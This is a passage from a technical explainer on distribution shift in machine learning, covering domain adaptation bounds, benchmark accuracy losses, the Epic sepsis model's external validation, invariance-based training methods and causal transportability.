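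The idea behind the proof that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough can be shown with the numbers from 0 to 1, marked in thousandths. Training inputs are always odd thousandths, with the answer "no", and target inputs are always even thousandths. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each, so the divergence for cut-off rules is only about 0.004. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both distributions and so none can have a different answer in each. But the target answers could be all "no" or all "yes", and the data don't show which. If they are all "yes", no cut-off works for both distributions and λ is close to 1.

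The proof for covariate shift and a small λ uses a modified version of the reweighting example. Above 0.9, training inputs are odd points with the answer "yes", and target inputs are the even points between them. A cut-off at 1 works well for both distributions if the target answers are "yes", and a cut-off at 0.7 does if they are "no". λ is small in either case, but the learner has to guess which cut-off to use.

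These examples are contrived, since real answers rarely flip between neighbouring thousandths. A developer could exclude them by assuming that similar inputs have similar answers. The theorems show only that covariate shift does not imply this further assumption. Covariate shift is also a weaker constraint than it seems when there are far more possible inputs than examples. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that the same input will then seldom appear in both samples, so almost any pattern of answers is consistent with covariate shift.

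Stronger assumptions don't entirely remove the difficulty. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume that P and Q are closely related and that some rule in a small known class makes no errors on the target. Even then, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also identify settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target cases, which are often much cheaper to obtain than labels.

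### What a few target labels are worth

One labelled target case would be enough to distinguish the two worlds in the example with odd and even thousandths. A few labels would also help in the cow and camel example, where the wrong rule had the higher held-out accuracy. On 20 labelled target photographs, we would expect the background rule to make about 18 mistakes and the outline rule about 3. Choosing between two existing predictors takes far fewer labels than training a new one.

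When a developer does train on both kinds of data, the value of the training examples depends on how errors under P relate to errors under Q. Hanneke and Kpotufe studied this in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020). Call the amount by which a rule's risk exceeds that of the best rule in the class its excess risk. The transfer exponent is a number ρ for which

(excess risk under Q)^ρ ≤ C × (excess risk under P)

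for every rule in the class, where C is a constant. As they explain in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), n training examples then contribute roughly as much as n^(1/ρ) target examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 training examples are worth 10,000 target examples if ρ = 1, 100 if ρ = 2, and only 10 if ρ = 4.

If ρ is below 1, training examples are more useful than target examples. This can happen when P produces more cases near the boundary between the two answers, where a label is most informative. Transfer can also be easy in one direction and hard in the other. A digit reader trained on handwriting from both adults and children may learn all it needs to read children's writing, while one trained only on children's writing may not be prepared for adults'. The divergence d(P, Q) can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. But ρ also has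 a limitation, because the inequality implies that the best rule under P is also a best rule under Q, and a developer can't confirm this from training data.

Old training data can make a learner worse once there are enough labelled target examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed learners that minimise a weighted average of the error on old training examples and the error on labelled target examples. Using values close to those in the Amazon experiment, they calculated the weighting that minimises their upper bound on the error. Beyond about 3,130 labelled target examples, the best weight for the old data was zero, even if there was an infinite amount of it. This is because more target labels keep reducing the error, but more old data cannot remove the bias caused by the difference in distribution. The bound is loose, so the exact threshold should not be taken literally, but the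 review classifiers' test errors followed the same pattern.

### Learners that may decline

Letting the learner refuse some cases can also provide a guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced a version of this called PQ learning in 2020. A PQ learner receives labelled training examples from P and unlabelled target cases from Q, and returns a predictor and a selector that decides which cases to answer. For a chosen tolerance ε, it must decline at most a fraction ε of cases from P and answer at most a fraction ε of cases from Q incorrectly.

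The learner can do this by looking for disagreement between rules that fit the training data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) summarises the original algorithm, Rejectron, which starts with one predictor and searches for others that agree with it on the training examples but disagree with it on many target cases. It then declines to answer wherever they disagree. Suppose the right rule is known to be a cut-off on one number, and the training data show "no" for everything up to 0.4 and "yes" for everything from 0.6. All the cut-offs that fit lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the learner declines only in that gap. It answers "yes" at 5, far outside the training data, because all those cut-offs give that answer. If the true rule is not a cut-off, that answer could be wrong.

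As this example shows, a learner that can decline cases does not need the divergence to be small, but the basic version of the guarantee still requires a single rule from a known class to be right under both P and Q, which makes λ zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) notes that the labelling rule may change, and that no absolute limit can be guaranteed on how many target cases the learner declines. If the declined cases come mostly from one group of people, it recommends collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

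A coarser approach accepts or rejects the target dataset as a whole. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a learner that either rejects or returns a predictor with a guarantee on its target error. The learner must accept when the two distributions are identical, so it can't always reject. But it may still reject over a tiny difference, which would make it useless on most real data. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) therefore studies learners that must accept when the distributions are moderately close.

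In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that rejecting whole datasets and judging single cases are computationally equivalent if nothing is assumed about the distributions, although the first looks easier. Their proof converts a learner that judges whole datasets into one that judges single cases. If the original learner accepts, its predictor can answer every case. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between P and Q, which gives a weak test of which distribution a single case came from. Combining many weak tests divides the inputs into regions. The new learner uses the original learner's predictor in regions where the original accepts, and declines to answer where nearly all cases come from Q. Mistakes hardly matter where nearly all cases come from P, because target cases are so rare there.

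Halfspaces are rules that multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. Because of the equivalence, an efficient learner of either kind that worked for halfspaces under all distributions would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. So even for this very simple class of rules, the guarantee can be available in principle while the computation is out of reach.

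Researchers have found two ways round this. One is to assume that the training distribution has a convenient shape, such as a bell curve. The other, which Klivans and colleagues introduce for halfspaces, assumes nothing about either distribution but lets the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the target cases. The learner can then locate the boundary precisely, answer when an input is clearly on one side, and decline to answer when it is near the boundary. Neither result extends to large neural networks.

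### Whether the data must match

Training data don't have to match the target distribution. A matching sample is enough for the standard guarantee, but a developer can also get a guarantee from data with different proportions, or even from data that share no inputs with the target. The developer does need a justified link between the answers in the training data and those in the target, at least for the cases where the predictor gives an answer. Labelled examples from P and unlabelled cases from Q can't establish that link, however many there are, so it has to come from knowledge of the problem or from target labels.

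Checking a finished predictor can require only a modest number of labels. If someone sorts 500 randomly chosen emails from the new office by hand, Hoeffding's inequality gives the spam filter's error rate there to within about 6 percentage points, with 95% confidence, whatever mail the filter was trained on. The estimate applies to the new office's mail at the time those 500 emails arrived.

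## How is distribution shift measured, and how much accuracy is lost?

Researchers measure the effect of a shift by comparing a predictor's accuracy on two labelled test sets, one from P and one from Q. The loss in accuracy is hard to interpret unless we know how the test sets differ, so researchers put much of their effort into choosing the second one.

### Repeating the original collection

The mildest test is to collect new data by the original method. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar upload period, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new images than on the original test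 images.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Older CIFAR-10 method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| Best ImageNet model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| AlexNet, an early deep network, on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

If e is a model's error on the original test set and e′ its error on the new one, then

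e′ − e = (R_P − e) + (R_Q − R_P) + (e′ − R_Q).

The last term is sampling error, which is at most about 1 percentage point for 10,000 images at 95% confidence. The first is overfitting to a test set that developers had reused for almost a decade. The better, mostly newer models lost less accuracy, whereas overfitting should have hurt the newest models most because their developers had tuned them for longest. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the loss mainly to the middle term, which is that the new images were slightly harder despite the effort to match the old ones.

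Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this difference to the matching itself. Researchers can match photographs by the share of crowd workers who accept the label, but a handful of workers gives a noisy estimate. Suppose 90% of workers would accept a clear photograph and 60% an unclear one, and clear photographs make up 90% of the old pool but 30% of the new one. Among photographs that exactly eight out of ten workers accepted, 94% of the old ones are clear but only 41% of the new ones, so the two groups differ in difficulty despite having the same score. After measuring again and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues found that only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point loss on ImageNet remained unexplained.

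### Altered images, new places and missing regions

Researchers can control the shift more tightly by adding artificial corruption, such as fog, noise or blur, to an existing test set. The objects and labels stay the same, so only the corruption can explain a loss. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 classifiers, for example, lost 56 points of accuracy on pixelated images. But a model that copes with artificial corruption may still do badly on natural shifts, as the thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) points out.

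To measure natural shifts, researchers usually withhold a whole place or period from training. WILDS, a collection of such datasets, includes animal photographs from automatic cameras at new locations, and satellite images from 2016 to 2018 for models trained on images from 2002 to 2013. In Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, a model must detect tumour tissue in slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Because hospitals differ in how they both stain and photograph tissue, this test measures the total loss without separating the causes.

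Materials scientists can use the same design by withholding every compound that contains a given element, or a whole family of crystals. A random split would leave close relatives of most test compounds in the training set, making the model look better at predicting new materials than it is.

Two kinds of shift can occur in tabular data. In diversity shift, the target cases come from a region of inputs that the training data lack, but the process that produces the answers stays the same, as in the braking example at 120 km/h. In correlation shift, a feature that went with the answer in training stops doing so or reverses, as the background did with cows and camels. TableShift, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no tasks, uses real shifts in tabular data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared LightGBM with a smooth model under diversity shift only. It chose the missing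 regions with an evolutionary search for the cases that a simple learner predicted least accurately.

The median loss in R² across the 22 datasets was 0.365 for LightGBM and 0.23 for the smooth model. On laptop prices, LightGBM lost 2.7, which is possible because R² can fall far below zero. These losses are larger than an arbitrary gap in the data would cause, because the search was designed to find gaps that reduce accuracy.

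### The accuracy line

Recht and colleagues found that they could predict a model's new score closely from its old one. On ImageNet, the relation was

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

Miller and colleagues tested how widely such lines occur, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on P against its accuracy on Q, scaling both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. The points lay very close to a line for many shifts, with an R² of 0.984 for the satellite images and above 0.99 for re-collected CIFAR-10 images. Ben-David and colleagues' bound only limits how much worse a model can do on Q, so it does not imply this linear pattern.

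A simplified model shows where a line could come from. Suppose the inputs of two classes form bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, with centres μ and −μ and spread σ. A classifier that projects inputs onto a direction θ of length 1 and checks the sign is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift multiply the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also move the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. The accuracy becomes

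Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ) ).

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so θ·Δ is only about 1/√d. Dropping that term leaves

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P).

For example, if α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on P gets 88% on Q, and one with 99% on P gets 95% on Q. Every linear classifier falls near the same line, provided its training gave it no information about Δ.

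More data from P doesn't change the line either. Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and all the models stayed on the line. Extra examples from P therefore improved accuracy on the shifted images too, but only by the amount the line predicts.

To tell whether a training method does anything more for shifted data, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness, which is a model's height above the line:

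effective robustness = accuracy on Q − accuracy the line predicts from P.

On the ImageNet line, a model with 80% accuracy on the original images should get 68.6% on the new ones. If it gets 73%, its effective robustness is 4.4 points. This measure can mislead by itself. Suppose a new training method lowers a model's scores from 80% and 68.6% to 70% and 62%. The line predicts 57.5% for a model with 70%, so effective robustness has risen from zero to 4.5 points, although the model is now worse on both test sets. The paper therefore adds relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images that the method causes, which here is −6.6 points. Few of its 204 models had positive values on both measures, and none had large values on both. Some later image-text models scored well above the line, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training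 (CLIP)* (2022).

### Where the line breaks

The line is an observed pattern, and Miller and colleagues found exceptions to it. Camelyon17 has no clear line, even when each model's results are averaged over ten training runs. On the animal photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

Random noise is an exception that the simplified model helps to explain. When the researchers added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the R² of the line was only 0.44. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, so independent noise changes the shape of the image distribution as well as its spread. When the noise had the same correlations as the images, R² rose to 0.93. The model doesn't explain every exception, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a description of a shift whether a line will fit.

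### A sepsis model in use

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was based on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

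In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

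With an alert threshold of 6, the counts in the study work out as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the hospital stays with an alert involved sepsis. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning could have helped most.

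The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 reflects differences in how the model was evaluated as well as the move to another hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and left out scores that came after the intervention. The same medical record could therefore have a different correct label in each evaluation, which is concept shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients.

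When researchers later gave the model only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, it did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model seems to have relied on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Its inputs included antibiotics, for example. These signs helped it predict Epic's label, but a warning is of little use once the doctor has started treatment.

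Performance also varied widely between hospitals. Outside evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. But models don't always perform worse at new hospitals. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports that a different tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, had an AUC of 0.80 in internal validation and 0.81 in external validation.

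Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same places. Counting only the scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the second version's AUC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

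This is a large improvement, but its cause is uncertain. The second version uses a different algorithm, and Epic trained it on the same clinical definition of sepsis that the evaluation used, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. All four health systems had also tuned it locally, so the study didn't measure how well it works without local data. Even after tuning, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. At those thresholds, 74% to 87% of flagged encounters did not involve sepsis.

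### Predicting accuracy without labels

Ideally, a hospital would estimate a model's accuracy on its own patients before labelling any records. One method uses the model's confidence in its answers. The developer takes held-out cases from P and finds the confidence threshold where the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of unlabelled target cases above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy on Q. Another method measures how often different models agree on the target cases, and relies on agreement following the same kind of line as accuracy.

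In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the models' true accuracies. This correlation is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses that order. They counted a method as effective when the correlation was above 0.7.

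| Dataset | What changes | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Repeated collection | 5 |
| FMoW | Year and region of satellite images | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 2 |
| CheXpert | Patient group in chest X-rays | 1 |
| CelebA | Sex of people with blond hair | 0 |

The agreement method had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. On Camelyon17, where accuracy doesn't follow a linear trend, its correlation was −0.64, so a hospital that used it to choose a model would probably have picked one of the worse ones.

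CelebA shows why these methods fail under correlation shift. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently misclassify blond men. Methods that rely on the models' confidence count these mistakes as correct answers. The cow and camel predictor had the same problem. When Yu and colleagues split another dataset by category, without such a misleading feature, the five methods they tried worked reasonably well.

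Even a correlation of 1 would show only that a method ranks models correctly. The method could still overestimate every model's accuracy by 20 points, so it cannot replace checking a model on labelled target cases.

### Shifts missing from the benchmarks

The choice of datasets limits all these findings. Of the 29 datasets in ODP-Bench, 27 are for image classification and two are for text classification, so they give little information about long written answers or systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Researchers also have no complete list of possible shifts from which to draw a fair sample. An average loss across benchmarks therefore describes the shifts that people chose to collect, and the loss in a new application may be much larger or smaller.

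Labels can also hide errors. The 2026 sepsis evaluation counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the clinicians both missed a case, the evaluation recorded the patient as not having sepsis and the model as correct.

Some shifts also happen before anyone can build a test for them. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital. Software could in principle watch for such changes, but the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* says there is still no established best practice for detecting shift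 in complex real-world data.

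## Can assumptions about what stays the same replace target data?

A hospital with no labelled records can still use a model trained elsewhere if it knows what its patients have in common with those in the training data. Every algorithm needs some assumption of this kind, so researchers have tried to find plausible ones and build training methods around them. Many of these methods use training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, because a pattern that holds in all of them seems more likely to hold in a new one.

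### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from a small example. In each environment,

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

We can think of X₁ as rainfall, Y as the level of a river and X₂ as the reading of a gauge in the river, all measured as differences from normal. The task is to predict the river's level. In the first training environment σ² is 10, and in the second it is 20. Fitting by least squares gives these coefficients:

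| Inputs | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall only | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Rainfall and gauge | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the rule that uses rainfall alone is the same in both environments. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the data, would still produce a rule that relies mostly on the gauge, because the mean squared error is below 1 with the gauge and 10 or 20 with rainfall alone. But if the gauge jams at 100, the two-input rule from the first environment predicts a level of about 91 on a day with normal rainfall, while the rainfall rule works as well as before.

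Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the best predictor is the same in every training environment. Searching for them directly is hard, so the practical version adds a penalty to ordinary training. If Φ is the predictor and R_e is its risk in environment e, the method minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + κ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where w multiplies every prediction and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The slope is zero if making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error in that environment. Multiplying the gauge reading by 0.96 is slightly too much for the first environment and slightly too little for the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. In this example, the only linear rules without any penalty are the rainfall rule and the rule that always predicts zero. The rainfall rule has the lower error, so a large enough κ selects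 it.

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits. The label recorded whether the digit was below 5, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model using shape alone could be at most 75% accurate. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy on the test images and IRM reached 66.9%. On the training environments, IRM was less accurate than ordinary training, at 70.8% against 87.4%.

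This success depends on having enough environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of d others varies between environments. If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant rule when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, its solution relies on the varying features, even with unlimited examples from each environment. X-rays from different hospitals might vary in exposure, compression, markings and many other features. If there were 50 such features, a developer would need data from at least 51 hospitals.

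For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor exists that nearly minimises IRM's objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant rule on the training environments, but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor in a sufficiently different environment. If the varying features reverse their relation to the label there, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find this predictor, but IRM's objective barely penalises it.

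### Domain-adversarial training

A developer who has unlabelled target cases can use them to look for features that have the same distribution in the training and target data. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) do this with a three-part network in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses those numbers to predict the answer, and a domain classifier uses them to predict whether the case came from the training data or the target.

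The label predictor learns from the labelled training cases, and the domain classifier learns from both datasets. The feature extractor, however, minimises

(label loss) − κ × (domain loss),

so it learns to help the label predictor and mislead the domain classifier. A "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the domain classifier makes this possible in a single training run. It passes features forward unchanged, but multiplies the corrections that come back from the domain classifier by a negative number.

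Ganin and colleagues got better results than earlier methods on Amazon reviews and several image datasets. But the target error can still be high when the features are identical in the source and target data, as in the example of the hospital that stored its X-rays as negatives.

Matching features can also be the wrong aim when the answers occur in different proportions. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease at one hospital and 50% at another. If the features have identical distributions at both, any predictor that uses only them will diagnose the disease equally often at each. Its error rates at the two hospitals must then add up to at least 40 percentage points, even if a doctor could diagnose every patient correctly from the original images. In the river example, matching would penalize rainfall, the only reliable input, because its variance differs between the environments.

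### Worst-group training

Worst-group training makes a weaker assumption, that the target cases come from the same groups as the training cases but in unknown proportions. The developer records each training example's group, such as the speaker's accent. The algorithm repeatedly measures the error on each group, gives more weight to the groups with larger errors, and updates the predictor. The goal is to minimize the largest group error, since the overall error can't exceed it.

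If worst-group training raised the speech recogniser's error rate from 5% to 12% for the common accent and lowered it from 30% to 15% for the rare one, the overall error could not exceed 15% in any city with those two accents. But in a city where one speaker in ten has the rare accent, the overall error would rise from 7.5% to 12.3%.

This guarantee does not cover a third accent, or a relation that changes within a group. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions, minimising the largest error across environments amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors. The gauge works in both of the river's training environments, so relying on it lowers every such average.

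### The DomainBed comparison

A careful comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that these methods did no better than ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. For each domain, they trained on the others and tested on the one left out, training 45,900 networks in all. The methods had no access to unlabelled target images, so domain-adversarial training could only match features across the training domains.

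| Method | What has to stay the same | Average accuracy, seven datasets | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training domains | Coloured digits, settings chosen on target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The whole distribution | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | The best predictor, given the right features | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Domain-adversarial | The distribution of the right features | 66.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
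| Worst-group | The groups, but not their proportions | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

None of the eight alternatives to ordinary training beat its average by more than one percentage point. One reason may be how their settings were chosen. On coloured digits, averaged over three choices of hidden domain, IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers chose its settings with labelled images from the target domain. A developer without such images would probably choose settings by held-out accuracy on the training domains, which favours predictors that use colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

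The researchers attribute the strong results of ordinary training partly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). Augmentation also relies on an assumption about what stays the same. A developer who randomly changes the colours assumes that colour doesn't affect the answer, and augmentation helps if colour is what varies between domains. They also question how realistic some of the tasks are, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons.

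DomainBed's original results cover only image classification, with networks that are small by current standards. They show that invariance methods had no general advantage at the time, but a method could still help on a problem where its assumption holds.

### Using the order of the data, and adapting after deployment

More recent work has tried to avoid dividing the training data into environments, which is difficult if conditions change gradually. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses only the order in which the data was collected. An encoder turns each case into features, and a detector looks for signs that these features change over time.

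The detector measures the distance from each new case to its nearest neighbour among the cases so far, and records how that distance ranks among the other cases' distances. Without a shift, the ranks are spread evenly. A betting scheme starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and gains more when the ranks are uneven. If there is no shift, the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Training adjusts the encoder to keep these winnings low while still predicting the answers.

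In Majumdar's example, a robot learns a task from human demonstrations while the colour of the table changes slightly from one batch to the next. Features from ordinary training set off the detector because they contain the colour. The new method discourages the encoder from keeping the colour, so that the robot can work at a table of a very different colour. The method assumes that whatever drifted a little during data collection will change a lot later. If the lighting never varied during collection, training would do nothing to stop the robot from relying on it. The evidence so far comes from numerical experiments and a simulated robot.

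A model can also adapt after deployment using the unlabelled cases it receives, an approach Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered promising. A simple form of this test-time adaptation rescales new inputs to have the same average and spread as the training data. If a new scanner makes every X-ray brighter, rescaling corrects the difference. But if the X-rays are brighter because more of the patients are ill, rescaling removes evidence of the illness, and brightness alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

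Another form of test-time adaptation trains the model further on its own most confident answers. This can help if those answers are mostly correct, but a model that confidently mistakes blond men for women would reinforce that error. Test-time adaptation therefore uses target data but still needs an assumption about why the data changed.

### Transportability

When people already know what differs between two populations, they can use Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability to work out what carries over from one to the other. The theory starts with a causal diagram, where an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. A marker, S, points to whatever differs between the populations.

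Suppose researchers have tested a drug in city A and want to know its effect in city B, where patients are older. Age affects both recovery and doctors' decisions about who gets the drug.

```
S ──> age ──> recovery <── drug
       │                    ^
       └────────────────────┘
```

In ordinary practice, the probability of each combination is P(age) × P(drug | age) × P(recovery | age, drug). A trial that assigns the drug at random replaces the middle factor. The arrow from S points only to age, so only the first factor differs between the trial and a similar trial in city B. Therefore

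P_B(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ_age P_B(age) × P_A(recovery | drug, age),

where do(drug) means that the experimenters decide who gets the drug.

In the trial, the drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80% for patients under 65 and from 40% to 50% for older patients. In city A, where 80% of patients are under 65, the average gain is 26 percentage points. In city B only 30% are, so the gain is 16 points. The researchers can calculate this from the ages of city B's patients, without observing a single recovery there. What they need to measure depends on where S points:

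| S points to | What carries over from the trial | What to measure in city B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Recovery rates for each age group, with and without the drug | The patients' ages |
| Drug, because doctors prescribe it differently | The drug's average effect | Nothing |
| Recovery, because the local bacteria are resistant | None of the recovery rates | Recovery with and without the drug, in a new trial |

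The same reasoning lets a driver reuse the braking formula in the rain after measuring only the friction. But leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption. Omitting the one from S to recovery means assuming that patients of the same age respond alike in both cities, and data on their ages cannot confirm this.

### What robustness to every shift requires

Transportability theory applies when people express their assumptions as a causal diagram. A neural network has other inductive biases, but Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that it cannot cope with a wide enough range of new conditions without some causal knowledge.

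Their theorem concerns an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision to maximise its utility, a measure of success. One example is a classifier that picks labels to minimise its errors. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value.

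Suppose an agent is told which interventions have occurred, and its regret is at most δ after every possible combination and random mixture of them. Then one can reconstruct from its decisions an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities are at most proportional to δ, and with zero regret the reconstruction is exact. The theorem has three further conditions:

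- The best decision must depend on the distribution of the environment.
- The agent's decision must not affect its utility by changing the environment. This includes prediction tasks but excludes, for example, a robot that moves objects around.
- The environment must not be one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the outcomes but never the best decision.

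The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a lamp is lit. The lamp is normally lit with probability p = 0.3, but we don't know p. We tell the agent that somebody will switch the lamp on with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The lamp is then lit with probability q + (1 − q) × 0.3, so an optimal agent changes its guess from "off" to "on" when q passes 2/7. From that value of q, we can solve q + (1 − q)p = ½ to get p = 0.3. We then cover the lamp's motion sensor and repeat the test. If the agent's guess changes at a different value of q, the sensor influences the lamp.

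Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such shift. Together, the two results mean that training data can't provide this robustness if they don't determine the direction of causation. In the example where 80% of flu patients and 10% of patients with a cold have a fever, and half the patients have flu, the records fit equally well whether flu causes fever or fever causes flu. If every patient now takes a drug that suppresses fever, the absence of fever is no longer informative, so the probability of flu is still 50%. A learner that mistook fever for the cause of flu would put the probability at 18%, the figure for patients without a fever in the old records.

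The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable, even those it can't observe. A system that faces only a few kinds of shift may need much less causal knowledge, just as the drug researchers needed only the patients' ages. The theorem also shows only that a robust network's decisions carry the same information as a diagram, not that the network contains anything resembling one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem about agents that pursue goals, and suggests that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. It also shows that an agent can act optimally for immediate results without learning how its actions change the state of the world.

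### Learning the prior

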